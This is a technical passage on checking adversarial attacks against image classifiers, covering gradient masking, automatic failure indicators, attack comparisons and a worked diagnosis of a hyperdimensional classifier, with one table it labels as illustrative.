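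A positive control can catch errors that the slope test misses, such as a projection that undoes the step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises running any new attack on a model known to be breakable. A hyperdimensional classifier with the identity activation is convenient for this because the evaluator can check that the attack reduces accuracy to the classifier's exact robust accuracy.

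### Watch the attack run

The next check is to plot the loss against the number of steps for a handful of inputs. If the loss is flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero. If it zigzags, the steps are probably too long. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it rises smoothly but the margin stays positive, the likely cause is an inconsistent loss function, or a surrogate that the attack wrongly uses in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

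Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255, they say white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite one case that needed a million. They report that ten or more random starting points work well. If doubling the steps changes nothing, the attack has probably converged, but it may be at a poor local maximum.

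Computing time is a weak reason to stop an attack early. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. For an encoder with 784 inputs and 10,000 coordinates, 100 steps take about 1.6 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second or less.

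Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic indicators. They look for the following:

1. The gradient is exactly zero, or the software cannot compute it.
2. The loss changes by more than 10% on average across 100 random points very close to the input.
3. The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later input that the model classifies correctly.
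4. The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss, so the attack was still making progress.
5. The altered input fools a stand-in but not the real model.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

The third failure is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It matters for periodic encoders, where a later step can undo a successful attack. Keeping the best input found so far fixes the error.

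They reran the evaluations of seven defences, on 100 images each, and repaired the faults that the indicators revealed. The table shows five of the seven.

| Defence | What had gone wrong | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated softmax, zero gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss, last input returned, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
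| Random input transformations | Noisy loss, last input returned, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection | Gradients not normalised, attack stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues knew in advance that most of these evaluations were faulty, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect familiar failures but is weaker evidence that they detect unfamiliar ones. Two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators.

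Deep neural rejection matters most here because it places Gaussian support vector machines on top of a network's features. Far from the training data, these machines' scores are all low and nearly equal, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes tiny and the loss saturates. An attack using DLR reduced accuracy to 20%, while the same attack using cross-entropy reduced it to 2%. DLR is therefore not a safe default for kernel scores, and the evaluator should also run the margin loss.

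The second indicator can miss misleading gradients in Laplacian random features because it measures variation in the loss rather than in its slope. For example, if the loss is near 1, a term of 0.01·sin(1000t) changes it by at most 2%, well under the 10% threshold, yet dominates the gradient. A more direct check is to compute the gradient at two points one attack step apart and compare the signs.

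### Compare the attack with others

The comparisons below can expose a weak attack, but none of them can prove that a model is robust.

PGD, which takes many gradient steps, should break nearly every input that FGSM breaks in one. If it doesn't, PGD is stuck or its step size is wrong. PGD usually does better, which shows that recomputing the gradient helps, but both attacks may still use the same bad loss or surrogate.

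To scan along the attack direction, the evaluator computes the real margin at perhaps 20 to 50 points between the original input and the end of the step. If the margin turns negative and then positive again, the step was too long. A scan without this pattern rules out an overshoot only along that line.

**Larger budgets.** A bigger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise with ε. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ten equally common classes, accuracy can't exceed 10% at ε = 0.5, and it should reach 0% at ε = 1, where an attack can turn any image into any other. For Euclidean budgets on MNIST, Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of another class is below 9. If a model appears more robust than these limits allow, the attack has failed.

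It is less clear what an attack's success at large budgets proves. *Keep It Real* (2025), which attacks defences that compress images before classifying them, argues that if a model consistently fails at high budgets, its robustness at low ones is more likely to be genuine. This argument is weak for periodic encoders, because a large enough change to the input brings accuracy down to chance even if the gradient is useless.

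Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with unlimited budgets on six respected robust networks, using ten images for each. The attacks failed on between two and ten images per network, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That is a strong conclusion, because an attack that fails over a long distance may still search a small region well, and they don't show lower accuracies for these networks at the original budget.

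*Keep It Real* also uses a better test, replacing the gradient with random noise in an attack on one compression defence. The attack did about as well as before, so the paper attributes the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking. The evaluator should run this control at every budget, since it takes almost no extra work. If the attack does better with the real gradient than with noise, the gradient carries some information, though possibly only a little.

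**Gradient-free attacks.** If a gradient-free attack does better than a white-box gradient attack, as SPSA did against Laplacian random features, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks input by input, because equal averages can hide many inputs that only the gradient-free attack breaks. If the gradient-free attack does worse, the gradients may be good or the gradient-free attack may be poor. Randomised models defeat many gradient-free attacks, and ZOO's small steps mostly failed against random forests.

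**Transferred examples.** The evaluator crafts adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the target. The usual sign of masking is that these examples work better than a white-box attack. For the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, the designers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while examples from another network left 67%. Athalye and colleagues point out that this result already revealed the masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a spiking object detector, where transferred images had almost no effect and white-box attacks had a strong one. But transfer can also fail because the two models differ too much, and the study left query-based attacks to future work.

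**Random sampling.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools the model on an input where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improving. Finding none is very weak evidence that no such point exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

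The evaluator should count an input as broken if any of these runs broke it. Yadav and colleagues also estimated a boundary distance for each of 388 FashionMNIST images by combining AutoAttack with bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of budgets still in question. Bisection assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would fail at every smaller one, so a single unlucky run can push the estimate too high. The result is an upper bound on the distance.

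### What the warning signs miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and larger perturbation budgets don't raise the success rate. They warned that the list might be incomplete, but designers of defences began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that their gradients were sound.

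*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that obfuscates gradients but shows none of the five signs. The defense, parametric noise injection, adds random noise to a network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD left an adversarially trained network with 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

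Carlini and colleagues say that their much longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. Pintor and colleagues likewise warn that a more powerful attack may succeed even when no indicator triggers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes checklists for giving yes-or-no answers when masking is a matter of degree, and proposes metrics instead.

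Recent work relies more on automation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 checklist, with fixed settings and four varied attacks. Three follow gradients: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the targeted DLR loss, and a targeted search for the nearest boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search. AutoAttack is a reasonable baseline for a smooth model, but on a classifier with steps or lookups, the gradient attacks need a surrogate that it doesn't provide.

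*Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for masking before the main attack by combining three signals. One is the gap between white-box and black-box results, and another is a robustness score called RDI. The third is the first-order stationary condition, which for an infinity-norm budget is

ε·‖g‖₁ − g·(x′ − x)

where g is the gradient at the attack's final input x′ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. It measures how much more the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear, so a finished attack should bring it to zero. A zero gradient does the same, which is one reason to combine it with other signals. *Auto-ART* reports that its screening detects masking in 92% of the configurations that it flags. That figure concerns false alarms and leaves open how many masked models raise no flag.

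### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a hyperdimensional classifier for MNIST that uses the sinusoid encoder with 10,000 coordinates and a length scale of 2. The budget is ε = 0.1 in the infinity norm, so one full step in random directions shifts a typical phase by about 1.4 radians before clipping. The software multiplies every cosine by 10,000 before the softmax, and the evaluator wrote the backward pass by hand.

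The accuracies in this table are invented to illustrate the reasoning. They don't come from an experiment.

| Run (ε = 0.1 unless stated) | Illustrative accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% | Robust accuracy is at most 94% |
| Random signs, one step | 90% | A useful gradient must do better than this |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 93% | Weaker than blind changes, so the attack is broken |
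| FGSM, margin loss | 90% | The inputs now change, but the gradient carries no information |
| FGSM, margin loss, corrected derivative | 57% | The gradient is informative |
| Same direction, best of 20 lengths | 46% | The full step overshoots on 11% of the images |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 24% | The single-step result said little about robustness |
| PGD, 100 steps of 0.01 | 13% | Ten steps were too few |
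| PGD, 200 steps of 0.01 | 12% | The attack has nearly converged from this start |
| PGD, 200 steps, ten starts, each wrong class in turn | 9% | Some images needed another route |
| SPSA | 22% | No sign of masking, which is weak evidence |
| Images transferred from a neural network | 71% | No sign of masking, which is weaker evidence still |
| Broken by any run above | 8% | Robust accuracy is at most 8% |
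| Random signs, ε = 0.5 | 15% | Blind changes alone nearly reduce the model to guessing |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 0% | The attack does better than blind changes at this budget too |

The evaluator's first result, 93% under FGSM, is misleading because most of the altered images are identical to the originals. After the multiplication by 10,000, any cosine margin above about 0.01 gives a gradient of exactly zero in single precision, so FGSM leaves those images unchanged. This is the second fault, which the margin loss fixes.

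The images now change, but the attack does no better than random signs. In double precision, the measured slopes along ten random directions disagree with the computed ones and often have the opposite sign. The evaluator finds that the code uses cos(2Bx) where the correct slope is cos(2Bx + b). Since b is random in every coordinate, the computed gradient is unrelated to the true one. A slope test with the original loss in single precision would have missed the error because both slopes would have been zero. A test on the small worked example from the section on encoding matrices would also have missed it, because b = 0 there and the two expressions are equal.

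Correcting the derivative makes the slopes agree, so the code is no longer in doubt. The scan then reveals the third fault. On 11% of the images, the full step overshoots a region where the prediction is wrong. Steps of 0.01 shift the phases by only about 0.14 radians, so the gradient stays reliable over each step, and these smaller steps remove most of the remaining accuracy. The fourth fault can't occur here, because the encoder is smooth and the attack uses no surrogate.

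The two runs at ε = 0.5 show why the blind control is needed at every budget. With the faulty derivative, accuracy would also have fallen to about 15%, and an evaluator without the control might have concluded that the attack was working.

If PGD had levelled off at 50% instead and no other run had broken more images, the evaluator could have concluded only that these tests revealed no fault in the attack. To show that the remaining images are safe, the evaluator would need a lower bound on their distance to the boundary, such as the one Yeung and colleagues compute from the largest singular value of the encoding matrix.
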